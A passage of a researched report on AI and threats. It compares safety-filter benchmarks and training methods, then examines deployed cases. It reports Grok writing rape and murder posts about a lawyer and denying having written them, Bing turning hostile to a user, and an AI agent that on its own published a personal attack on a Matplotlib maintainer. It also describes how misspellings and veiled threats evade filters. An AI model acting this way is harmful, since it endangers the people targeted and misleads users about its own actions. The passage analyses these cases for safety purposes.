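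These figures are optimistic because they assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the first filter wrongly flags a harmless message, such as a villain's speech, the second is more likely than usual to flag it too. Still, a company has good reason to add a review before it bans an account or, in some cases, contacts the police because of a flag.

### Published scores for threats

Researchers often compare filters by plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve, called AUPRC. It is 1 for a perfect filter and about equal to the share of harmful text in the test set for a filter that scores at random. AUPRC therefore tends to be lower for rare categories.

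The table lists the published scores most relevant to threats and harassment. The scores for OpenAI's current model come from *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), but OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024. Perspective's score is for its threat label.

| Filter | Category | Test set | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Harassment | OpenAI's public set | 0.619 |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Hateful threats | OpenAI's public set | 0.727 |
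| OpenAI, current | Harassment | OpenAI's public set | 0.832 |
| OpenAI, current | Hateful threats | OpenAI's public set | 0.711 |
| OpenAI, current | Threatening harassment | OpenAI's public set | 0.637 |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Closest match to "threat" | Jigsaw comments | 0.614 |
| Perspective, 2022 | Threat | Jigsaw comments | 0.749 |
| Llama Guard, 2023 | Violence and hate, in replies | Meta's own set | 0.835 |

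OpenAI's score for harassment rose a lot between the two versions, but its score for hateful threats did not. Threatening harassment has the lowest score of all 13 categories, while sexual content has the highest, at 0.950. The rarity of threatening harassment may explain part of the gap. Its score understates how many threats the service flags, because a threat that the model labels only as violence is still flagged but counts as a miss for threatening harassment.

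Filters tend to do best on tests from their own developers, because a filter learns the rules behind its training labels and other people's tests follow different rules. On replies in Meta's test set, Meta's Llama Guard scored 0.835 for violence and hate, and OpenAI's classifier scored 0.725. On OpenAI's test set, with all harms combined, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.856 and Llama Guard 0.847. Perspective scored highest on comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it.

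Several filters have no separate category for threats. ShieldGemma counts physical threats as harassment, and only 239 of the 4,500 examples in its test set were harassment. Qwen3Guard puts threats under "Unethical Acts", along with stereotypes and defamation. The original Llama Guard had no specific guidance on harassment.

An outside test also found that filters were better at detecting unsafe text than at naming the kind of harm. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined nine collections into 32,460 examples with 15 kinds of harm. Without retraining, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 80 for telling safe from unsafe text, but an average of 27 for naming the right kind of harm. Llama Guard 3 scored 70 and 4. The category scores were low partly because each filter had learned a different list of categories. Retraining on the new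 list raised both filters to about 90 for detecting unsafe text and 70 for naming the harm.

The improvement did not carry over well to new sources. The retrained Qwen3Guard's F1 for unsafe text fell from 91 on the first test to 37 on two collections the researchers had held back. Its accuracy fell much less, from 89% to 81%. These figures imply that more than half of the first test was unsafe but less than a quarter of the held-back text, so the smaller share of unsafe text explains some of the drop in F1.

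Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers repeating earlier experiments on toxic training data, such as those by Gehman and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues, will then have to score the outputs with a different classifier, so the new figures will not be directly comparable with the old ones.

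### Filters that read a policy

A traditional classifier learns from thousands of examples that people labelled according to a company's policy, not from the policy itself. If the company changes its policy, it has to label new examples and train the classifier again.

Llama Guard partly removed this limit by taking a list of categories as part of its input. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that a harmful example violated and changed the correct answer to "safe", which taught the model to apply only the categories listed in its input. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.837 with its own categories and 0.872 with OpenAI's category descriptions and a few examples for each.

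OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight reasoning model released in October 2025, classifies text according to a policy that the developer writes. It reasons about how the policy applies before reaching a decision, and the developer can read this reasoning to find out why it flagged a message. A site for crime writers could allow threats between characters but forbid threats against real people, and could change that rule by editing the policy.

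OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger version an F1 of 82.9 on the company's 2022 test set, slightly above the 79.8 of GPT-5 Thinking, a much larger model. On a harder internal test that required applying several policies to the same text, the larger version got every policy right 46.3% of the time. This score understates its accuracy on individual policies. A model that applied each of six policies correctly 88% of the time would get all six right about 46% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The report's figures for "harassment/threatening" measure how the model behaves as a chatbot, not how well it detects threats.

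OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and expensive to run. A traditional classifier may therefore be the better choice for a stable category with plenty of examples.

Even a filter that can apply any written policy needs one that has been carefully thought through. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that some operators would allow and others would block. Strict mode treats this text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. On prompts from the Aegis test set, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. On OpenAI's test set, it scored 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose mode. Neither mode is more accurate in general, because the people who labelled the two sets disagreed about what counts as unsafe. *FlexGuard*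 (2026) also found that filters' performance varied with the strictness of the policy they were tested under.

### Threats without violent words

"Remember what happened to the dog" is a threat if the sender killed the recipient's dog, but otherwise it only recalls a past event. No classifier, however good, can tell which is meant from the sentence alone. A filter that reads the whole conversation might be able to, but only if other messages mention the dog.

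Other veiled threats are recognizable to people who share a culture or a history. Zeng and colleagues list "implicit cultural harm" among ShieldGemma's limitations, and Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard's training data limits its common sense. Neither paper reports how often its filter misses such threats. High scores on general test sets are weak evidence that a filter catches them, because it can score well by detecting open hostility.

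Misspelling can also defeat a filter. Markov and colleagues found that their model handled typos and deliberately disguised text badly, although its training data contained some misspelled words.

### Harmless text that looks threatening

Filters also learn to associate groups of people with the abuse those groups receive. Early versions of OpenAI's classifier confidently labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. Markov and colleagues traced a similar error on the phrase "all immigrants" to the classifier's training data. Of the 21 training examples containing that phrase, 17 were hateful, and one of the other four was a warning that people who threaten to kill immigrants will go to jail.

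To fix this, the researchers generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with a group of people or an object such as a black blanket, and labeled the insults hateful only when they were about people. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the classifier's AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551 but did not eliminate the bias. The word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score, and "her" could still raise its sexual score.

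Such errors are likely to fall on people who describe themselves with words that others use as insults. Dialect can cause similar errors, as it did in Perspective's scores for text resembling African American English. Google tried to reduce this bias in ShieldGemma by swapping one identity for another in training examples and keeping the same label. Zeng and colleagues warn that the model's answer may still change depending on which identity is mentioned.

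OpenAI's violence category covers any text that depicts violence or physical injury, so a filter would be correct to flag a survivor's account of an assault, but an operator would be wrong to block it. The same applies to novels and films. OpenAI's example of a flagged item is a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. A chatbot's refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. An operator who blocks everything flagged could therefore hide both a survivor's message and the helpful reply to it.

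The tests described here report scores by category of harm, so they do not show how often a filter wrongly flags text by survivors, novelists or people using reclaimed slurs. An operator who serves these groups would need to collect examples of their writing and measure the false-positive rate.

### Languages other than English

Only about 5% of the examples in OpenAI's 2022 training set were not in English. Inan and colleagues trained the first Llama Guard entirely on English examples, and Google generated ShieldGemma's artificial examples only in English. OpenAI says its current model is more accurate than the previous one across forty languages.

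The Qwen team used F1 scores to compare several filters on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts. The filters included Qwen3Guard, run in strict mode, and WildGuard, another open filter.

| Filter | English | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
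| Qwen3Guard 8B | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |

WildGuard was the best of the four in English but nearly useless in Arabic, so an English score is a poor guide to performance in other languages. Qwen3Guard's score fell much less, probably because its developers translated training examples into 15 other languages, but in loose mode it averaged only 43.9 on the less common languages. The test measures toxicity in general, so results for threats could differ. A single score for Arabic can also hide differences between dialects. *SalamahBench* (2026) tests the dialects separately.

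### Why good labels are scarce

Because threats are rare, even a low error rate among the people who label training data produces many false alarms. If annotators read a million random messages containing 1,000 threats, and mislabelled 1% of the threats and 1% of the harmless messages, they would correctly label 990 threats and wrongly label 9,990 harmless messages as threats. About 91% of the messages labelled as threats in the classifier's training data would then be harmless.

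Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. They selected some messages at random, some that scored high and some that scored near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. This raised the share of hateful threats from 0.03% to 0.67%, or from about two to about 40 in every 6,000 labelled messages. However, a veiled threat that the classifier confidently scores as harmless can enter the training set only through the random sample.

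Disagreement over labels is harder to fix. Mo and colleagues had three AI models from different companies label their 32,460 examples. The models agreed on both whether the text was safe and which harms it contained in only 62% of cases, and people had to settle the remaining 12,327. Full agreement was a demanding standard, because more than a third of the unsafe examples involved several harms. But a threat often does belong to several categories, and models trained under different policies can reasonably disagree about which.

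Google used three human raters for each ShieldGemma example and took the majority view. This gives each example a clear label but hides disagreement between raters, because a message that two of them consider threatening gets the same label as one that all three do. OpenAI instead held regular sessions in which annotators discussed difficult cases and refined their instructions. It also trained two classifiers on different halves of the data and used each to check the other's half. When auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of disputed labels were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed examples.

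### Writing threats to train a filter

If real threats are rare, a developer can use a language model to generate examples. For its 2022 system, OpenAI gave GPT-3 templates that specified the narrator, the kind of text, the writing level and a word that had to appear. Changing these details produced more varied examples. For rare subcategories, OpenAI gave GPT-3 a few real examples and had people label the output.

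The quality of the training examples mattered more than their number. When Markov and colleagues added a set of unchecked artificial examples twice the size of their existing training set, the classifier got worse. They had assumed that each example matched the instructions used to generate it, but a model asked for harmful text may write something harmless.

ShieldGemma relied much more heavily on artificial text. Its developers generated about 120,000 examples, added 14,000 from an Anthropic collection, and chose 15,000 that were varied and mostly difficult for an existing model to judge. People then labelled these, and 10,500 went into training.

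Refusal training makes it hard to generate threatening examples for training filters, because a chatbot that refuses to write threats will also refuse a safety team. The Qwen team used base models to produce unsafe replies, and *CHILLGuard* used an open-weight model whose safeguards other developers had removed. The Qwen team also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the filter would not learn to flag the phrase "how to make".

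Artificial threats are probably better for training filters that check a chatbot's replies than for training filters that check messages from people. Models write both the artificial threats and the replies that the filter has to check. A man threatening his former wife may misspell words, refer to shared memories and leave out whatever she already knows, and a template is unlikely to reproduce this.

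### Filters compared with refusal training

Filtering takes more computation than relying on the model to refuse, because a second model has to read every message. A small filter adds little computation. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion for the filters it was tested against. Careful review takes much more, and OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all the computation in some of its recent launches.

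Filters are usually quicker to change than a chatbot's own refusals, because changing what the chatbot refuses usually requires more training and a new round of tests. An operator can move a filter's threshold in minutes, and OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it can retrain a classifier. The company often launches a model with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks.

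Traditional filters can also be slow to update. Mo and colleagues point out that retraining a filter to catch a new harm can make it worse at catching old ones. Their solution, RouteGuard, uses one model to select which of five specialist filters should check a message, so a developer can add a specialist without retraining the others.

Reply filters and refusal training cover different failures. A reply filter can catch a threat after a jailbreak has defeated the model's refusals, or when a companion chatbot threatens its user without being asked. Refusal training can use the model's understanding of the whole conversation, which a small filter may lack. Using both helps most when they fail on different messages, but a polite, veiled threat may get past both.

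Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are filters that anyone can download for free. Many chatbots are also free to download, and a person who runs one at home can leave out the filter.

A developer can also use a filter to train the model before releasing it. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard to reward a small chatbot for safe replies. When safety was the only goal, the chatbot's refusal rate on a test made up mostly of harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%, and WildGuard classified 98.1% of the replies as safe, up from 64.7%. A large Qwen model classified 86.5% as safe. Unlike a separate filter, the effects of this training stay with the model when someone downloads it, although further training can weaken them.

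## Cases from deployed chatbots

Cases from real use involve actual harassers and targets, unlike tests, which use requests that researchers wrote. In the best documented case, xAI's chatbot Grok published rape fantasies about a Minnesota man at the request of other users. In other cases, chatbots impersonated a stalker's victim, encouraged another stalker, or became hostile to people without being asked. The evidence about causes ranges from a company's experiments on its own product to remarks that a defendant made on his podcast.

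### Grok and Will Stancil

xAI owns the chatbot Grok and the social network X. An X user can mention Grok in a post, and its reply appears in the same public thread. Will Stancil is a Minneapolis lawyer and political commentator who often argues with far-right accounts on X.

The timeline below is based on Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025).

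| Date in July 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 | Elon Musk, who runs xAI, announces that Grok has improved significantly |
| 6 | xAI adds a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated |
| 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A separate code update brings back a set of old instructions |
| 8 | Grok praises Hitler and writes violent posts about Stancil; xAI removes the line added on 6 July and stops Grok's text replies |
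| 9 | Musk writes that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" |
| 11 | xAI apologizes and blames the old instructions |

Stancil counted hundreds of the posts in one day. They described his rape and murder, and some explained how to pick the lock on his front door or dispose of his body. Less than four weeks earlier, a gunman had killed a Minnesota lawmaker and her husband in their home. Stancil told The Minnesota Star Tribune that Grok disturbed him less than the people prompting it, who kept pushing it to be more extreme.

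These users asked for the abuse, as OpenAI's testers had asked for the GPT-4 letter. But a user who has a private chatbot write a threat still has to send it, whereas Grok itself posted its replies where Stancil and a hostile crowd could read them.

Stancil asked Grok why it would now write things it had refused to write two days earlier. Grok answered that Musk had loosened its filters. News reports quoted this reply, but it is poor evidence of what caused the change. Stancil's question already implied that something had changed, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what its developer did. According to Stancil, Grok also denied writing posts it had just written.

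### xAI's test of the instructions

In its apology, xAI said it had traced the behaviour to three of Grok's old instructions. One was to be blunt and not worry about offending "politically correct" people. Another was to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, however unsavoury, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

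The company says it found the lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. To test an instruction, engineers can collect posts that led to abusive replies, run them through the model with all the instructions, then delete one line and run them again. They need many replies for each version because sampling makes replies vary. If abuse falls when the line is removed and returns when it is restored, the line helped cause the abuse.

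Instructions can also work together, as these invented results show.

| Instructions in the system prompt | Abusive replies per 100 test posts |
|---|---|
| All of them | 60 |
| All except "reflect the tone" | 50 |
| All except "keep it engaging" | 52 |
| All except those two | 4 |

Here, removing either line does little because the other is almost enough by itself. An engineer who deleted only one line at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

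This kind of ablation is close to a controlled experiment, since the model and the posts stay the same and only the instructions differ. It is much better evidence than the timeline. xAI removed the 6 July line on the same day it took Grok offline to deal with the old code, so an outsider cannot tell from the dates whether the line or the old code mattered. NPR's early report pointed to the 6 July line, which is not among the three lines xAI later blamed.

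The explanation is also plausible, because a model instructed to match the tone of a thread full of rape fantasies will probably write another one. Stancil's remark about earlier refusals is independent evidence of a sudden change, although "two days ago" is too imprecise to distinguish between the two updates.

But xAI was investigating itself, and it published its conclusion without the test posts, the number of replies or the rate of abuse with and without each line. The technical passage mentions only "undesired responses", so Willison (2025), who reproduced it on his blog, introduced it as "presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". xAI may have run its tests mainly on antisemitic posts, in which case they are weaker evidence about the threats to Stancil.

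xAI also had an interest in blaming a few stray lines, because that explanation implies that the model itself is sound and the problem is easy to fix. But none of the three lines is an instruction to write violent content, and a model with robust refusal training should decline to write a rape fantasy about a named man even when instructed to be engaging. Musk's complaint that Grok was too compliant fits this evidence better than xAI's explanation does. The old instructions probably triggered the behaviour, but weak refusals probably made it possible. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* points out that xAI publishes its system prompts but very little about how it trains Grok, so outsiders can examine only the part of the system that xAI blamed.

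### After the posts

X deleted many of the worst posts. xAI removed the old code, published the new system prompt and said it had reorganized the whole system. It also said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it.

The revised prompt again told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but only if empirical evidence supported them. Restoring a version of that line suggests that xAI believed its own finding that the line was harmless, though it may simply have wanted to keep it. Another new instruction told Grok not to engage directly with users who seemed to be manipulating or provoking it. This might not have protected Stancil, since many of the people targeting him asked openly for what they wanted.

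Stancil saved screenshots and said he was considering legal action, but he does not appear to have sued. A claim would have raised the difficult question of whether a provider is liable for words its users requested. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's posts, and Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot.

Musk's companies have since faced lawsuits over a different kind of Grok output, sexualized images. AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) describes suits that two state attorneys general filed in November 2026.

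### Stalkers who used AI

In most criminal cases that involve stalking and AI, the defendant wrote the threats himself and the AI system supplied something else.

| Person accused | What the AI system reportedly produced | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Florence, Massachusetts | Conversation in the character of a victim | Facts that he admitted in court | Nine years in prison |
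| Brett Dadig, Pennsylvania | Encouragement and dating advice | His own public remarks | Nearly four years in prison |
| James Strahler, Ohio | Sexual images | His guilty plea | 15 years in prison |
| A woman's former boyfriend, California | False psychological reports about her | Her complaint against OpenAI | Civil suit filed in April 2026 |

Florence's case is the most reliably documented. In the US Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted building at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. He gave them one victim's name, image, and personal and professional details. If a stranger asked one of these chatbots where she lived, it could reply with her real address and invite them over.

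Nothing in that reply is hostile, so a filter looking for threats would pass it. It was dangerous because the address was real and the woman had never agreed to any of it. A platform could catch this more easily by checking for a private person's name combined with a home address when someone creates the character than by screening its replies later.

The victim received dozens of distressing messages and calls from strangers, but the chatbots may not have caused them, because Florence had also posted her details and altered photographs on at least 15 websites. According to the US Department of Justice, he used a total of more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms to target his victims over 16 years.

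Dadig harassed 11 women in several states, many of whom he had met or approached at gyms. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, and threatened on his podcast to break women's jaws and fingers. The US Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) notes that the indictment described him relying on a chatbot's advice during the stalking.

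Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* reports that Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". By his account, it told him that his critics were a sign that he was relevant, that he should keep posting and messaging women, and that he might meet his future wife at a gym.

This evidence of encouragement comes from a man with reasons to exaggerate it. The full chats would show whether he told ChatGPT about the court orders and the frightened women, or only that he was lonely and wanted to get married. Suggesting an athletic club to a lonely man is ordinary dating advice, but telling him to carry on after he has described following women home would be a serious failure. McGlynn and colleagues argue that models trained on users' approval tend to affirm what a user says when they should challenge it, and this concern about sycophancy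 applies to both possibilities.

Dadig's lawyer offered another explanation, telling the court that his client had bipolar disorder, was severely ill at the time and had been hospitalized three times that autumn, TribLive reported. Both explanations could be true, since a person in that state may be especially receptive to praise. In October 2026 the judge sentenced Dadig to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

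Strahler received his much longer sentence in September 2026. Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that it was the first under the Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images published without consent. His crimes included threats of violence as well as real and AI-generated sexual images. The US Department of Justice states that his threats mentioned his victims' home addresses, but it describes only images, some of them showing children, as AI-generated. The length of his sentence therefore indicates little about AI-written threats.

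### Reports written to humiliate a woman

The California lawsuit comes closest to a case in which a model wrote the harassment. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a woman identified as Jane Doe alleges her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write documents in the style of clinical reports that described her as abusive, dangerous and psychologically defective. She alleges that he then sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

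She argues in her complaint that the model changed the nature of the harassment, because the man could not otherwise have written such long and authoritative documents so quickly. The claim is reasonable, since few people can write a convincing psychological report in an evening without help. Such a report may contain no threats or swear words, so neither a toxicity score nor a test built on requests for threatening letters would reveal the problem.

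The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes the complaint's further allegation that the man used ChatGPT to encode and transmit a death threat to Doe's family. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to send Doe overt death threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If he had already composed the threat that ChatGPT encoded, the chatbot helped him deliver it but did not originate it.

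No court has ruled on these claims. On 13 April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers. The logs are the most important evidence in the case because they should show what he asked for, what the model wrote and whether it ever refused.

### Images of Caitlin Roper

Safeguards on text do little to stop threats made with images. Caitlin Roper works for Collective Shout, an Australian activist group that campaigned in 2025 against video games glorifying rape and incest. She received hundreds of harassing posts, most of them on X. The New York Times' *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025) describes AI-generated images of her dead, and videos of her in a blue floral dress that she owns and once wore in a newspaper photograph.

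The reported AI material was mainly images and video, but some of the harassers also claimed to have used Grok to research how to find the women at home and in local cafes. If this is true, they got practical information from a chatbot, but they may have invented the claim to frighten the women.

X removed some posts and accounts, but told Roper that other pictures depicting her violent death did not break its rules. When she published examples of the abuse, X locked her account for showing gratuitous gore. A text filter can make the same mistake of treating a victim's evidence of abuse as a violation.

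### Abuse that nobody requested

Grok may have abused one of its targets without being asked to. On the day of the Stancil posts, it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. It then made an antisemitic remark about her surname. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the floods, and the tagged account seemed to have no connection to it. A user may well have asked Grok who the woman was, but the accusation and the remark went far beyond answering that question.

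In February 2023 Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, asked it for its honest opinion of him. It called him a threat to its security and privacy. Microsoft blamed very long conversations for much of Bing's strange behaviour that month and limited each one to five turns. Von Hagen's exchange took only a few messages, however, so length cannot have been the whole cause. A web search for his name returned accounts of a conflict between him and the chatbot, and a hostile reply was a natural continuation of that story.

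Companion apps have also sent users unwanted sexual messages. McGlynn and colleagues searched more than 2,300 studies for work on chatbots and violence against women and girls, and found only 12 that dealt with it. Six of these concerned a single app, Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier. They blame much of the abuse on the apps' design, including training on users' conversations and tuning that rewards an app for holding people's attention. Both causes are plausible, but a user's complaint cannot show which applied, because only the company can see how it trained the app.

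In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected code the agent submitted because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for contributions. The agent then researched his history and wrote and published the post without anyone's help, accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. The post was a personal attack on a private individual but contained no threat of violence.

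The agent's anonymous operator later said that he had not told it to write the post. He had given it a personality file that encouraged strong opinions and included an instruction not to back down. If his account is true, the case resembles that of Grok, which had instructions to be blunt, and that of the simulated prison guard, who became hostile without an abusive personality. But no outsider could confirm that the operator was not involved, and an operator who had ordered the attack would have good reason to deny it.

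Researchers have shown that fine-tuning on ordinary-looking data can make small models threaten their users. None of the deployed chatbot cases described here has been traced to such training. Where the trigger is known, the instructions or the material in the conversation offer a simpler explanation.

### When a provider reports a user

In September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, wrote to Claude that she was about to attack the local sheriff's office, and about 20 hours later that she had got a new gun. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'*, takes this sequence from the arrest report. Anthropic's automatic system flagged the messages, a human reviewer judged the threat credible, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

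She told them she used Claude as a diary. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, which carries up to 15 years in prison. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the offence requires making the threat in a way that lets another person view it. It is debatable whether a private chat meets that condition, since another person saw hers only because Anthropic's system selected it for review. Under *Counterman*, prosecutors may also have to prove that she was reckless, which will be difficult if she believed nobody would read her messages.

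The strongest argument for reporting users to the police comes from British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's account months earlier over conversations about gun violence. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that staff considered telling the police, and that the shooter later opened another account. OpenAI had decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral, so the ban blocked one account without warning anyone. The province is now suing the company.

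OpenAI's reporting of a user to law enforcement seems to have worked as intended in May 2026, when the company alerted the FBI to a Florida man, Darren Zhou. Over two months, he had described to ChatGPT a plan to rape, kidnap and kill his former girlfriend, naming weapons he claimed to have bought and giving details of her movements. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that detectives compared the chats with anonymous messages she had saved and found details unique to Zhou. The comparison helped to identify who sent the messages, but it does not show that ChatGPT wrote them. Zhou pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation, during which he may not contact her or have weapons.

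The main objection to reporting users to the police is that it can harm people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 100 of them are planning an attack and write about it. If the company correctly reports 90 of those and wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the rest, the police receive about 1,090 reports, of which roughly 1,000 concern harmless people. Each of those 1,000 reports could send armed officers to the home of a novelist, or of someone who was angry and alone late at night.

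People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to report them, including some whom a calm reply might have helped. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, acknowledges the tension between privacy and prevention and notes that users can turn to many other chatbots. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider to report them.

Human review is necessary, but it can be too lenient as well as too strict. Doe alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated her former boyfriend's account in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that an employee restored it the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. Doe reported him to OpenAI that November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, took no further action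 against him.

Reporting is easiest to justify when a user names a target and describes both a plan and the means to carry it out, as Zhou did. Anthropic had good grounds to alert someone about the Bonita Springs messages, which named a target and a gun and claimed that an attack was imminent. Whether a felony charge was the right response is a separate question, because the provider only decides what to report, and the police and prosecutors then decide whether the user gets a medical assessment or a prison sentence.

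### Cases that never become public

Stancil could document what Grok wrote because it appeared in public and he took screenshots before X deleted it. If users had made the same requests in private chats, he might never have known. Court records have a similar bias, because they cover only people whom police identified and prosecutors charged. Neither source covers people who gave up on a threatening letter because a chatbot refused to write it.

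Collections of cases have the same gaps. The AI Incident Database's entry on Stancil, *Incident 1198*, relies on two news reports. An automatic classifier labelled the AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional, although the entry says that users reportedly prompted Grok for the material. A count of causes across such entries would partly reflect how the classifier assigns labels, and the number of entries is a better measure of press coverage than of how often chatbots threaten people.

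A single case also rarely shows what would have happened without the chatbot. Florence began harassing women about 15 years before he built one, and Dadig made his threats in his own voice. To estimate how much a chatbot contributed to the harassment, an investigator would need the complete chat logs, the dates of the messages victims received and a record of the person's behaviour before he started using it. Police and courts can obtain all of these, but they seldom publish the logs.

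## Surveys and chat records

To estimate how often chatbots help people harass others, researchers can use surveys about the abuse people have received and logs of what people have asked chatbots to write. But people who receive threats seldom know whether a program wrote them, and the logs don't show whether anyone sent the messages.

### Women in public life

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey that researchers at City St George's, University of London, oversaw in late 2025. In *Tipping point*, Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 641 women in 119 countries who work mainly as journalists, activists, human rights defenders or writers. Of these, 70% had experienced online violence in the course of their work. The term covers threats and harassment as well as surveillance, image abuse and the publication of private details.

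The researchers also asked whether, "to the best of your knowledge", any of this abuse had involved AI. Of the 558 women who answered, 23.8% (about 133) said yes. The options were yes, no and prefer not to say, so a woman who didn't know had to guess or skip the question.

*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same survey, adds figures for manipulated images and the effects of online violence. The women surveyed could select more than one profession, so the groups in the table overlap.

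| | Writers and other communicators | Human rights defenders and activists | Journalists and media workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that AI was involved in abuse | 30.3% | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| Deepfakes or other manipulated images | 9.7% | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| Diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression | 38.7% | 26.0% | 24.7% |
| Diagnosed with or treated for PTSD | 21.9% | 14.9% | 12.8% |
| Censor themselves on social media | 49.6% | 42.6% | 45.3% |

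Of all the women surveyed, 6% (about 38) had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated images. Even if AI produced every one of those images, roughly 95 of the 133 women who reported AI-assisted abuse must have been reporting something else. Some may have meant written threats, and others automated accounts, cloned voices or an algorithm that spread a hostile post. Posetti and colleagues do not separate text from images, so the survey gives no figure for AI-written threats.

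The survey also used snowball sampling. The organizers sent it through professional networks they trusted, and recipients passed it on to others. The figures could be too high because women who have suffered abuse have more reason to respond, or too low because women whom abuse has driven out of public life are harder to reach. Posetti and colleagues say the results cannot be generalized.

McGlynn and colleagues cite the 23.8% figure under a heading about rising AI-assisted abuse. Such abuse may well be rising, but Posetti and colleagues give no earlier figure for comparison.

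### What online abuse does to its targets

About a quarter of the women had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression that they linked to online violence, and 13% for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Some 41% censored themselves on social media and 19% at work. One journalist told the researchers that she had resigned because of the pressure and was living on rice porridge.

Posetti and colleagues compared women journalists' answers with those from a similar survey in 2020. The share who censored themselves on social media rose from 30% to 45%, and the share who linked online violence to offline attacks, stalking or harassment rose from 20% to 42%. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, but politics and social media also changed in many other ways, and the two samples only partly overlap.

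None of these results compares AI-assisted abuse with other abuse. Writers reported the most AI involvement and the most mental illness, but they also reported slightly more online violence overall, and only about 120 of them answered each question. To find out whether AI made the effects worse, researchers would have to compare women who had received AI-assisted abuse with women who had received similar amounts of other abuse.

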